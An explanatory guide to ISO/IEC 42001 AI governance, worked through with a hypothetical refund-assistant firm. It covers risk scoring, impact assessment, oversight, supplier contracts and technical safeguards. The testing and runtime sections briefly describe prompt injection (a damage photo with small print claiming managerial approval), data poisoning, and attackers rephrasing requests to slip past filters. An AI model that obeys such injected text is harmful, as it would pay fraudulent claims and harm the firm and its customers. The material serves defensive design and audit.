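Multiplying the ratings also distorts the comparison. Suppose a severity of 3 stands for a loss of about €50,000 and a severity of 5 for about €5 million. A 95% chance of wrongful refunds then costs €47,500 a year on average, while a 5% chance of a leak costs €250,000, more than five times as much, even though the leak has the lower score. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that grids of this kind can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that they do worst when the rarest events are also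 the most severe. Many AI risks probably fit that description.

The firm could describe scenarios instead. In one, a fraudster opens ten accounts, discovers that the assistant accepts a photo of a damaged parcel as proof, and sends the same photo from each account. Unlike with a score of 15, the firm can see from this description where to intervene, for example by comparing photos across accounts. Scenarios work well for rare or unfamiliar risks, but they take longer to write, depend on who takes part, and are hard to rank once there are 40 of them.

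Scales make it easier to compare many risks, which matters because clause 6.1.2 requires a process whose repeated use can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". The firm can test consistency by having two teams score the same risks separately. If one team gives the leak a 2 and the other a 4, the method needs work. But agreement is weak evidence of validity, since both teams can be wrong. The standard permits either method, and the firm would do best to use both by writing a short scenario for each serious risk, scoring it, and recording the reason for each rating next to the number.

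### Assessing the impact on people and society (clause 6.1.4)

Refused claims scored only 8, so the firm could leave that risk untreated. Staff gave it a severity of 2 because they rated the harm mostly from the firm's point of view. The shops save money when the assistant turns a customer away, and the firm expected only a few complaints.

Clause 6.1.4 requires a separate impact assessment that starts from the people affected, in the particular setting and countries where the system runs. The organisation must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment. This clause comes after the one on risk assessment, but according to the standard's introduction, organisations need not follow the requirements in the order listed. Doing the impact assessment first saves the organisation from scoring its risks twice.

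At the refund firm, support staff tell the assessors that older customers often give up after one refusal, and that some of them lost €80 they couldn't spare. The firm raises the severity of refused claims from 2 to 3. This raises the risk score from 8 to 12, which is above the limit and higher than the score for the data leak. The firm now has to act on a risk it was about to accept, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A severity of 4 would raise the score to 16 and put refused claims first, ahead of wrongful refunds.

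In May 2025, ISO/IEC published guidance on these assessments as ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*. It covers how to run the process and what to document, and includes a sample template and a list of types of harm and benefit. It contains recommendations rather than requirements, so an organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without following it.

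ISO/IEC's final draft of January 2025 suggests that an organisation could use a short form to sort its systems and fully assess only those it considers high-risk. It should then document what counts as high-risk. This saves work for a company with 200 minor AI tools, but a system that someone wrongly marks as low-risk on the short form never gets a full assessment. Someone might easily make this mistake with the refund assistant if the form covered only the size of each payment.

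The draft also lists changes that should prompt an organisation to consider a new assessment, including changes to the intended use, the users, the data, the system's performance and the law. The organisation should complete the assessment before making the change. For example, the refund firm should reassess the assistant before letting it issue vouchers or selling it to pharmacies, where a refused claim could leave someone without medicine.

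Clause 6.1.4 doesn't require the organisation to consult the people affected, and it lets the organisation decide whether to show them the results. Both limits reduce how much outsiders can rely on the clause. An assessment written entirely by the product team could satisfy it, though it would probably miss what the support staff knew.

### Choosing safeguards and checking them against Annex A (clause 6.1.3)

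For each unacceptable risk, the organisation selects a way of dealing with it. NIST's framework names mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk as possible responses. The refund firm could avoid large wrongful refunds by not letting the assistant handle claims above €500 at all. It could transfer the cost through a contract that makes the shops bear the losses, but the same number of wrongful refunds would still go out. Transfer is even less use to a customer with a valid claim, who gets nothing from a contract between the firm and the shops. The firm decides to mitigate all three risks:

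| Risk | Before | Safeguards | Expected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds | 5 × 3 = 15 | An employee approves refunds above €100, and each account has a monthly refund limit | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Refused valid claims | 4 × 3 = 12 | Customers can take a refusal to an employee, and staff check a sample of refusals every month | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Exposed customer data | 2 × 5 = 10 | The software lets the assistant open only the orders of the customer who is logged in | 1 × 5 = 5 |

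All three scores in the last column are now below 10, but the firm forecast them before it had any results. If employees approve each request within four seconds, the likelihood of costly wrongful refunds might fall only to 4, leaving an unacceptable score of 12. In the middle row, if the severity of refused claims is 4 rather than 3, the expected score is also 12 and the firm needs further safeguards.

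Under clause 6.1.3, the organisation determines which safeguards it needs before it turns to Annex A, so it uses the list to check its own choices. A firm that instead starts from the list and ticks off the 38 items may end up with a complete set of policies but no limit on refunds per account, because Annex A doesn't mention refunds.

An organisation has good reasons to adopt a listed safeguard where one fits, because Annex B provides guidance on it, auditors must know the whole list, and customers can compare it across suppliers. But the listed safeguards are general. "AI system operation and monitoring", for example, doesn't mention the split claims that the refund firm needs to watch for. The firm's own safeguards can fit the risk exactly, but the firm then has to write down what each one should do, since an auditor has no published guidance to consult. In practice, organisations often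 combine the two kinds. Monthly checks of refused claims, for instance, are one way to carry out the listed safeguard on monitoring. The standard also lets an organisation borrow safeguards from other sources.

### Writing the Statement of Applicability (clause 6.1.3)

The Statement of Applicability records the outcome, with a reason for every safeguard that the organisation includes as well as for every one that it leaves out. A note to the standard's definition adds that it must reflect all the risks the organisation has identified, along with the safeguards for them. A full Statement for the refund firm would account for all 38 Annex A controls as well as the firm's own safeguards. Five rows might look like this. The titles of the listed safeguards come from NIST's comparison, which gives them under the matching Annex B numbers, such as B.6.2.4 for A.6.2.4:

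| Safeguard | Applied? | Reason | Risk | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 AI system verification and validation | Yes | A new version could expose data or refuse valid claims | Exposed data, refused claims | Test report for the current version |
| A.6.2.6 AI system operation and monitoring | Yes | Tests before release can miss wrongful refusals | Refused claims | None yet; monthly checks start in March |
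| A.7.6 Data preparation | No | The firm buys its language model and does not train or adjust it | None identified | Supplier contract |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Yes | Customers need a way to report a wrong refusal | Refused claims | Complaints log |
| Firm's own: employee approval above €100 | Yes | No listed safeguard covers approval of individual payments | Wrongful refunds | Approval records for last month |

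The reason for excluding data preparation is useful because an auditor can check it by asking the engineers whether they have ever trained the model on old conversations. If they later start doing so, the reason will no longer be true and the firm must revise the Statement. An auditor might also argue that the firm already prepares data when it assembles its test conversations, which would make the current exclusion too broad.

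The last column goes beyond what clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires. ISO/IEC 27001, the security standard, requires the equivalent document to state whether each safeguard is in place, but ISO/IEC 42001 requires only the safeguards and the reasons. A Statement can therefore conform without showing whether a safeguard is running or only planned. An organisation that wants an informative Statement should include the column, even where the entry is "none yet".

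### Accepting the residual risk (clause 6.1.3)

Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks. At the refund firm, those risks score 6, 9 and 5, but the managers can't tell much from the scores about what they are accepting. Suppose customers make 30,000 valid claims a month. A likelihood of 3 for refused claims then means that the managers accept up to an even chance that the assistant will wrongly refuse more than 600 valid claims a month on average. The plan should include this description because some managers who would approve a 9 might hesitate when they read it.

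It also matters who signs. The head of the refund product may have a bonus that depends on sales, and neither the head nor the shops lose money when a customer gives up. The standard doesn't require the customers' agreement or a signatory who is independent of the product. A firm could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the product, such as the head of legal affairs.

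Managers who dislike a result can also change the criteria. If refused claims scored 12 after treatment, they could raise the limit from 10 to 13 and accept the risk without spending anything. The standard allows an organisation to revise its criteria, and it may have good reasons to, but raising the limit in the same week as a score above the old one is a warning sign. Anyone can spot this by comparing the dated versions of the criteria.

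### How the choice goes wrong

A scope that leaves out the riskiest system is often the easiest fault to find, because an outsider can compare the scope statement with the company's product list. If the refund firm's website advertises an applicant-ranking tool but its certificate mentions only "customer-service AI", nobody outside the management system has checked how the firm manages the ranking tool. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the tool being new, but the firm should be able to say when it will extend the scope.

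Poor reasons for exclusions are harder to find, since a company need only show its safeguards to outsiders "as appropriate". If a company does share its Statement, a column of identical "not applicable" entries suggests that nobody considered the safeguards one by one. Some exclusions also contradict known facts. For example, the refund firm couldn't credibly exclude A.10.3, the control on suppliers, because its only product runs on another company's model.

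The opposite fault is a Statement that lists every safeguard as in place. If all 38 have the same date and nobody's name next to them, someone may have quickly filled in a template. A customer can easily test this by choosing one safeguard that should produce a record every week, such as the approval rule, and asking for last week's record with the personal details removed. Auditors sample records in a similar way. Residual risk scores that all fall just under the limit, or that stay the same after a serious incident, suggest that staff chose the numbers to fit the result.

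The last common fault occurs after certification, when a company overstates what its certificate covers. Elmer notes in a footnote that ServiceNow's certificate covers only the management system, but claims in the main text that it validates that "ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards and requirements" and refers to "certified AI services". A reader who skips the footnote could easily conclude that an auditor had approved the products. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certifiers, which NABCB also reproduces, requires certifiers to forbid clients by contract from implying that the certifier has certified a product or service, or that the certificate applies to activities outside its scope. If a client does so, the certifier must act, and its options range from requesting a correction to withdrawing the certificate.

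Other companies make the limits easier to see. New Relic's *ISO 42001 standard*, a page from a company that sells software for monitoring computer systems, says that the certificate doesn't cover every service on the company's platform. It names two excluded services, both versions of a tool called Pixie, and lists the four office locations covered. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows the company's security and privacy audits in a grid, with a row for each product and a column for each framework. Two of the eight enterprise products are in scope for only two of the three frameworks. The grid doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001, but the same format would work for it.

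A supplier's certificate also doesn't cover its customers. AWS tells companies building on its services that they are "not automatically certified by association". If the refund firm ran its assistant on a certified cloud service, it would still need its own scope, risk assessment and Statement of Applicability.

A buyer can check most of this in a few minutes. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on and must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products. The buyer should look for the product's name, the company's role and the date of the Statement, because a Statement from August 2025 gives little information about an agent launched a year later. If the company is vague, the buyer can ask the certifier, which must normally disclose a client's scope and the status of its certificate on request. The Statement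 itself is the most informative document. If a supplier won't show it even under a confidentiality agreement, the buyer has to trust a list of safeguards without seeing it.

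## Organisational safeguards and the evidence that they are in use

A Statement of Applicability lists the safeguards a firm has chosen, but employees have to carry out many of them, for example by approving payments, answering complaints and deciding whether a new version is ready. An auditor relies mostly on records to check whether employees do this, and some records are much better evidence than others. A signed policy shows only that the policy was written and signed. A log of refund approvals is better evidence because it grows as employees do the work, and a firm would struggle to invent a year of entries in the week before an audit.

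### Roles and authority

Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities and to make them known in the organisation. Control A.3.2 also requires the organisation to define roles for its AI work. Neither specifies which roles an organisation needs, how senior the people in them should be or how much time they should have for the work.

Assigning responsibility for AI risks is a strong safeguard when each serious risk has a named person with a budget, access to the data and a written list of decisions they can take alone. It is a weak one if the refund firm only names its head of product as "AI risk owner" on a chart, without telling them first. With the strong safeguard, the person responsible for wrongful refunds can, for example, lower the €100 approval threshold without asking anyone. If they lowered it after a bad week in March, the dated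 change in the software is good evidence that the role exists in practice, and much stronger evidence than minutes of a meeting they attended.

Other codes are more specific. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* calls for ownership of cyber security among both executive and non-executive directors, and for formal reports at least every quarter. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for separating the people who run a risky activity from the people who monitor it. This applies to models that pose "systemic risk", such as the risk of major accidents or of losing control of an AI system, so it might cover the company that supplies the refund firm's language model, but not the refund firm.

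Commitment 8 of the code, which *AI Act Documents*, an online collection of texts on the Act, reproduces, divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the code | A possible equivalent at the refund firm |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk committee, or an independent body | A non-executive director who reviews the figures each quarter |
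| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them | The head of the refund product |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | The head of legal affairs |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | An auditor from another department |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires impartial internal auditors, but it would let the head of the refund product both run the product and monitor its risks. The code forbids this at large companies, although smaller companies get simpler rules. The code also requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these responsibilities. A chief risk officer has little real power if they can't run a test because the product team is using all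 the computers.

Commitment 8 is still open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to read it, concentrates on these four responsibilities because they most need clarification. It interprets their wording, legal context and purpose, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the results to set priorities and draw up a detailed checklist. It also considers *effet utile*, the principle that a reading of EU law should give a rule practical effect. That principle probably counts against treating job titles alone as enough to satisfy Commitment 8.

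A checklist could nevertheless encourage companies to do just that, because the code requires them to describe the allocation in a written safety framework, and a description is easy to check. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cover an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee, but a company can earn the credit by including them in its framework. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, has drafted a template framework with sections on resources, risk culture and readiness for incidents. Templates like this should improve the documents, but a complete framework will reveal less about any one company as more companies copy them.

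The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard such as EN 18286. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that companies may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Authority to stop a release

Suppose the refund firm plans to release a new version of its assistant on 1 December, just before the busiest weeks of the year. On 29 November, tests show that the new version refuses 1 in 30 valid claims, above the firm's limit of 1 in 50. The head of legal affairs, who monitors the risk, wants to wait, but the head of product has promised the new version to 40 shops.

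In the weak version of this safeguard, the head of product must "consult" legal affairs but can release the new version even if legal affairs objects. In the strong version, the release software blocks every release until the head of legal affairs approves it. Only the chief executive can overrule that decision, in writing and with a reason, and the board receives a copy. The head of legal affairs can also withdraw a version that is already running, since some faults appear only after release.

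ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't clearly require any of this. NIST's framework includes an item on deciding whether a system's "development or deployment should proceed". When NIST matched this item to the final draft of the standard, it listed controls on responsible use, intended use, design processes and testing. None of these controls specifies who can stop a system from going ahead. Commitment 8 of the EU code doesn't give its monitoring executive an explicit veto either. Even banks, which have long employed independent risk staff, often leave them out of this decision. *Most banks embed risk appetite into business decisions* (Ye, 2026) reports that these staff are more likely to be excluded when a bank launches a product or enters a market.

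Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides a recent example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model "when something looks wrong", and he describes several occasions when the company did so. It had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's reason, that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Separately, it delayed training its next model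 by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted that delay.

These decisions probably cost a lot of money, and Anthropic announced them eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. They are fairly good evidence that the company can hold a model back, but weaker evidence of a safeguard that a standard could rely on, because a chief executive can stop a release at almost any company. Evidence on whether someone below Amodei could have stopped a release he wanted would be more informative. Amodei calls the company's steps voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. An auditor of the pause would need the classifiers' test results, the threshold they missed, the name of the person who decided and the condition for resuming releases.

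A standard could quite easily require such a power, for example with this wording: "The organisation shall name a person who can stop the release of an AI system and who is not responsible for its sales." It could also require top management to give a written reason whenever it overrules this person. An auditor could check both requirements against the records of each release. EU medicines law already has a stricter rule of this kind, under which a manufacturer may not release a batch of medicine until a "qualified person" has certified it. But the qualified person has legal duties and can face suspension for neglecting them, and a voluntary standard can't create that kind of personal duty.

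It is much harder to require that the person stops the right releases. That would take a threshold, and the EU code lets each company set its own. A company that signs the code promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable by those criteria, and to explain the decision to the EU's AI Office. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from these companies, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena objects that the companies still decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. Amodei wants the law to go further and block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety improvements. A certification body has no comparable power, because a company can keep selling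 its product after the certificate is withdrawn.

If nobody at the refund firm has ever stopped a release, an auditor can't tell from the records whether every version was good or nobody dared to object. Evidence of overruled objections or late releases would help to settle this. The firm could also run a drill in which the head of legal affairs withdraws the current version on a Sunday morning. If this takes three days because only one engineer has the password, the head of legal affairs has little practical power to withdraw a release.

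### A channel for raising concerns

Control A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system. Annex B recommends, but does not require, letting people report confidentially or anonymously and protecting them from reprisals.

The refund firm's support staff knew that older customers were giving up on valid claims long before any manager did. A support agent has little reason to use a reporting channel that is an email address read by the head of product. A stronger channel would let the agent write anonymously to the head of legal affairs, promise a reply within ten working days and allow an appeal to a director. The best record is a log of the date of each concern, the reply and any change that followed, with names removed.

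If a firm of this size has logged no concerns in two years, it is more likely that staff don't know about the channel or don't trust it than that nothing has gone wrong. The EU code's examples of a healthy risk culture suggest ways to find out. They include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them, active use of the channels, and no retaliation against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. An auditor can also ask five support agents what they would do if they thought the assistant was treating customers unfairly.

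### Staff competence

Under clause 7.2, an organisation must determine what competence its staff need, make sure they have it and keep evidence of it. If it trains people to fill a gap, it must also evaluate whether the training worked. The organisation decides what counts as competent.

The refund firm could show every employee a 30-minute video followed by a quiz with unlimited attempts, but a record of 100% completion would show very little about how well they review claims. The firm would do better to test each reviewer, before they approve any real refunds, on 50 old claims whose correct answers it knows, and to repeat the test every six months with newer frauds. If nobody has ever failed, the test is probably too easy. The useful records are the scores and what happened to the people who scored badly.

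However, training does not fully protect people against errors in AI advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to assess its advice critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. The group that received advice without errors scored about 85%, while the group that received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%.

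### Responsible use and human oversight

Controls A.9.2 to A.9.4 require organisations to have processes and objectives for responsible use, and to use each system as intended. No control in Annex A is titled "human oversight". NIST matched its own item on human oversight to three controls, which cover design processes, technical documentation and information for users. The guidance in Annex B mentions reviewers who can override the system, but the organisation decides whether it needs them. The EU's AI Act is stricter and will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

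The refund firm's main form of human oversight is a rule that an employee must approve refunds above €100. Checking each request for two minutes takes 330 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs, whereas checking each for four seconds takes 11 hours. Four seconds is too short for a careful review, and an auditor can work out how long reviewers spend from the times at which they open and close each request.

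Reviewers also need information. If the screen shows only the assistant's summary ("vase arrived broken, refund €140") and a green approval button, the reviewer cannot tell whether the summary is wrong. A better screen would show the customer's photo, the delivery record and the account's earlier claims. Reviewers need the power to intervene as well. Those who must handle 60 requests an hour, or who can approve a refund with one click but need a manager's signature to refuse it, will mostly approve.

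Experiments suggest that even reviewers with all of this will miss many errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, and less than half the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from about 80% to about 20%. Refund reviewers are unlikely to have as much time, training or information as a radiologist looking at a scan.

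Reviewers may also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find objects in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Looking for a false claim is a different task, so these figures may not apply. But if 1% of the refund firm's 10,000 requests were false and reviewers missed 30% of them, the firm would still pay 30 false claims a month, even with paid reviewers checking every request.

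Human review is still useful, since reviewers in the same example would stop 70 false claims. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But the combination tended to do better where people were better at the task than the AI. The refund firm should therefore place its reviewers where they know something the assistant doesn't, for example that a certain courier breaks a lot of parcels. It could also have reviewers form their own view before they see the assistant's recommendation. This takes longer, and nobody has shown that it would work for refunds, but reviewers would form that view without the kind of suggestion that misled the radiologists.

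The firm can make a rough estimate of how well the review works from the approval log. If reviewers refuse only 10 of 10,000 claims, and other evidence suggests that about 100 are false, they are catching at most about one false claim in ten. For a more direct check, the firm can add 50 false claims to the queue each month and count how many the reviewers stop, with the software set to cancel payment on any they approve. The results are good evidence of whether the review is in use, because reviewers who aren't reading the claims will approve nearly all 50.

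The approval rule can catch only mistaken payments, because reviewers see a claim only if the assistant proposes to pay it. When the assistant wrongly refuses an honest customer, an employee sees the case only if the customer appeals or the case is included in the monthly sample of refusals.

### Information for users and incident communication

Appeals depend on customers knowing that they can appeal. Control A.8.2 requires the organisation to give users the information they need, but lets the organisation decide what that is. The refund firm could put "AI can make mistakes" on page nine of its terms and conditions. Or it could use the refusal message to explain that software made the decision, give the reason and offer a button that leads to an employee. An auditor can check the message in a minute by making a claim from a test account. The number of appeals shows whether customers use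 the button. If the assistant refuses about 600 valid claims a month and only six customers appeal, the message isn't working, even if it looks clear.

For incidents, control A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users, and it sets no deadline. Commitment 9 of the EU code shows how much more detailed a requirement can be. It gives companies these deadlines for a first report to the authorities, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

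| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The root cause analysis can come later, but is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. An auditor could verify these dates. It is harder to verify that a company has reported everything it should, because that depends on what counts as an incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the law covered an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but may not cover future ones.

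Under ISO/IEC 42001, the refund firm writes its own definition of an incident. A promise such as "We will inform affected parties promptly of significant incidents" commits it to almost nothing. A strong plan would require the firm to tell the shops within 24 hours if anyone's data leaks or if one fault causes more than 50 wrongful refusals, and it would name the person who sends the message. The timeline of the last incident shows whether anyone followed the plan. It should record when staff noticed the fault, when someone decided that it counted as an incident, and when the shops heard. If the firm has had no incidents, it can rehearse one. An incident should also lead to changes. If the firm's likelihood score for data leaks did not change after a leak in May, the firm probably did not learn much from it.

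### Suppliers and customers

Annex A has three controls on relations with other companies. The organisation must allocate responsibilities between itself and its partners (A.10.2), make sure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI (A.10.3) and consider its customers' needs (A.10.4). The standard doesn't specify who should do what. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) sensibly recommends giving each task to the company with the information and ability to do it. For example, the model company should test whether its model helps people to build weapons, and the refund firm should test whether the assistant understands a shop's returns policy.

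The rule is hard to apply when one company has the duty and another has the information. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. One of the examples is a customer-service system that closes a complaint automatically. The refund firm is in this position because it can't inspect the language model it buys, doesn't know what data the supplier trained it on, and may not notice when the supplier changes something.

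A contract can fill part of this gap. The firm can ask for 30 days' notice before the model changes, the right to stay on an older version for a while, and a warning within 24 hours of any security incident. The first two terms give it time to test a new version before customers use it. But a firm with 300 employees has little bargaining power. Large suppliers often offer standard terms that limit their liability, and even generous compensation would come only after the harm.

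The supplier's documentation also helps, because the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them information about what the models can and can't do. But these companies don't get the most detailed documents. Under the EU code, the AI Office can ask for a full account of a model's design, evaluations and safety measures, while the public gets at most a summary from which the provider may remove sensitive material. The refund firm might learn that its supplier tested the model against hackers, but it probably won't learn how well the model judges a photo of a broken vase, because the supplier may never have tested that.

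The firm can test that itself at least as well as any supplier could. It could keep 3,000 old claims with known answers, run them through every new version, and run them again each week to catch unannounced changes. But these tests only show how the model handles claims similar to the old ones, not what the training data contained, and they can't rule out that an unusual phrase would make the assistant pay anyone who types it.

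The supplier safeguard is weak if the firm only files the supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In a stronger version, records show that someone acted on the information they received, for example by delaying an update because a weekly test failed, or by asking the supplier a question and following up to get an answer. The firm has a similar responsibility to the shops and should tell them in writing which errors it checks for and which they must watch for themselves, such as errors that arise when a shop changes its returns policy without telling the firm.

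Some unknowns will remain whatever the supplier discloses, so the firm should also limit the damage a faulty model can do. A monthly refund limit on each account, enforced in the payment software, still applies if the supplier suddenly changes the model.

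## Technical safeguards across a system's life

A refund limit in the payment software is a technical safeguard because the software applies it to every refund, whether or not an employee is paying attention. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses technical safeguards mainly in groups A.6 and A.7 of Annex A, which cover an AI system from its data to its daily operation. *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), an identical national edition, contains their wording. Twelve of the 14 controls in these groups require the organisation to "document" something, and the other two concern technical documents and event logs. The organisation must therefore write down how it builds, tests and monitors a system, but it mostly chooses the techniques itself.

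### Data (A.7)

The organisation needs processes for managing the data it uses in development (A.7.2). It must record how it acquired and selected its data (A.7.3), where the data came from and what has happened to them since (A.7.5), and how it chooses methods for preparing them (A.7.6). Control A.7.4 goes furthest, because the organisation must set requirements for data quality and "ensure" that its data meet them, though it decides what those requirements are.

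The refund firm doesn't train a model, but A.7.4 also covers data that an organisation uses to operate one. The assistant reads each shop's returns policy. If a shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 and the firm keeps the old copy, the assistant will pay late claims, and no test of the language model would reveal why. A simple nightly check could compare the stored policies with the shops' websites and alert an employee to any difference. Other checks look for duplicates, missing entries and implausible values, such as a €4,000 claim for a pair of socks.

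A firm that trains its own model also needs safeguards for its training data. If its employees used to refuse most claims written in poor English, a model that learns from their decisions will probably do the same. Before training, the firm could compare refusal rates between groups of customers, and have two people label the same sample of claims to see how often they agree. It also has to consider data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to change the model's behaviour. Records of where the data came from help the firm remove everything from the same source as the planted examples, but they won't reveal the attack.

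### Requirements and design records (A.6.2.2 and A.6.2.3)

Before building a system or changing it substantially, the organisation must document the system's requirements and then its design. The refund firm could require that the assistant never refund more than the customer paid, which an engineer can turn into a check in the payment software. That would be better than writing that the assistant "shall be fair and reliable", which nobody could test.

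A design record is most useful when it gives the reason for a choice. Suppose the assistant can only send refund requests to the payment software and has no direct access to the bank account. An engineer who later thinks this step is unnecessary and wants to remove it can read in the record that it protects the firm if someone manipulates the model.

### Tests before release (A.6.2.4)

Control A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define and document measures for verification (checking that the system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its intended use), with criteria for using them. Read literally, the control doesn't require anyone to run the tests, but other parts of the standard largely close this gap. Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to implement its chosen controls and monitor their effectiveness, and A.6.2.5 requires it to ensure that "appropriate requirements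 are met" before deployment. Annex B suggests setting acceptable error rates but gives no figures.

Several kinds of test could satisfy the control. In a regression test, the firm runs its 3,000 old claims through each new version. In red teaming, testers attack the system as a fraudster would. They might try prompt injection, which means placing instructions to the model in text or images it processes. For example, a tester could upload a photo of a broken vase with small print saying that a manager has already approved the refund. Engineers can also test how the system handles faults, for instance by switching off the delivery database to see whether the assistant pays, refuses or passes the claim to an employee. The strength of the evidence from any of these tests depends on the number of cases and the pass mark.

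### Release and rollback (A.6.2.5)

The organisation must document a deployment plan. A common technique is a staged release, in which the new version first handles a small share of the work. If the refund firm starts with 1% of conversations, a bad fault affects about 65 conversations a day instead of more than 6,000.

Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one fails. Annex B mentions a rollback plan, though only as an example of what technical documentation can include. A firm that buys its model from a supplier can't always roll back completely. It can restore its own software and instructions within minutes, but has to run them on the new model if the supplier has withdrawn the old one. Rollback also doesn't recover money that the assistant has already paid out.

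### Limits while the system runs (A.6.2.6)

Control A.6.2.6 requires the organisation to define and document what the system needs for ongoing operation, including monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The controls in A.6 and A.7 and the guidance on them do not mention limits on tools, input filters or rate limits. These are some of the most useful safeguards for an AI agent, which takes actions as well as writing text. The organisation has to identify the need for them in its own risk assessment.

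A tool is a function that lets a language model do something outside the conversation, such as looking up an order or requesting a refund. The firm can give the assistant only the tools it needs, leaving out, for example, any that could change a customer's bank details. Software outside the model can then check that the order in each request belongs to the logged-in customer and that any refund is no higher than the price. This is safer than only instructing the model to follow these rules, because a clever message can get a model to ignore an instruction but can't change code that the model has no access to.

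An input filter checks each message before it reaches the assistant, and an output filter checks the assistant's answer or action before it takes effect. Either can be a list of rules or a second, usually smaller, AI model. An output filter might stop a reply that contains another customer's address. Filters block some harmless messages and miss some attacks. A customer who writes "ignore my last message, the vase was blue" may resemble an attacker, and a real attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version gets through.

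Rate limits restrict how often something can happen in a given period. If each account can request three refunds a day, a fraudster with ten accounts can still request 30 a day, so the firm should also limit the total. Suppose refunds normally come to €5,000 in a busy hour, and the software pauses all payments when the hour's refunds reach €15,000. A faulty version that starts paying everyone on a Sunday night would cost the firm at most €15,000 before someone has to look at it. The limit wouldn't stop a slow fraud that never exceeds the normal total.

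The firm can require human approval for costly actions. The payment software should enforce this rule and treat unanswered requests as refused. Because reviewers miss many errors, approval works best in addition to the automatic limits.

### Monitoring, documents and event logs (A.6.2.6 to A.6.2.8)

An AI system can get worse without anyone changing it. Annex B gives the usual reason, which is that the data it receives in use drift away from its training data. At the refund firm, fraudsters might start to use AI-generated photos of damage. The firm could monitor the system by comparing each day's share of refused claims and average payment with the previous month's figures and alerting an employee to a sudden change.

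The organisation must also decide what technical documentation the users, partners and authorities need, and give it to them (A.6.2.7). For instance, the firm might tell the shops that the assistant handles claims less accurately in German than in English.

Control A.6.2.8, on event logs, comes closest to naming a technique. The organisation decides in which phases to keep logs, but it must keep them "at the minimum when the AI system is in use". The control doesn't specify which events to record, so a log with only the time of each conversation might conform, but it wouldn't help anyone reconstruct how a wrongful refund happened.

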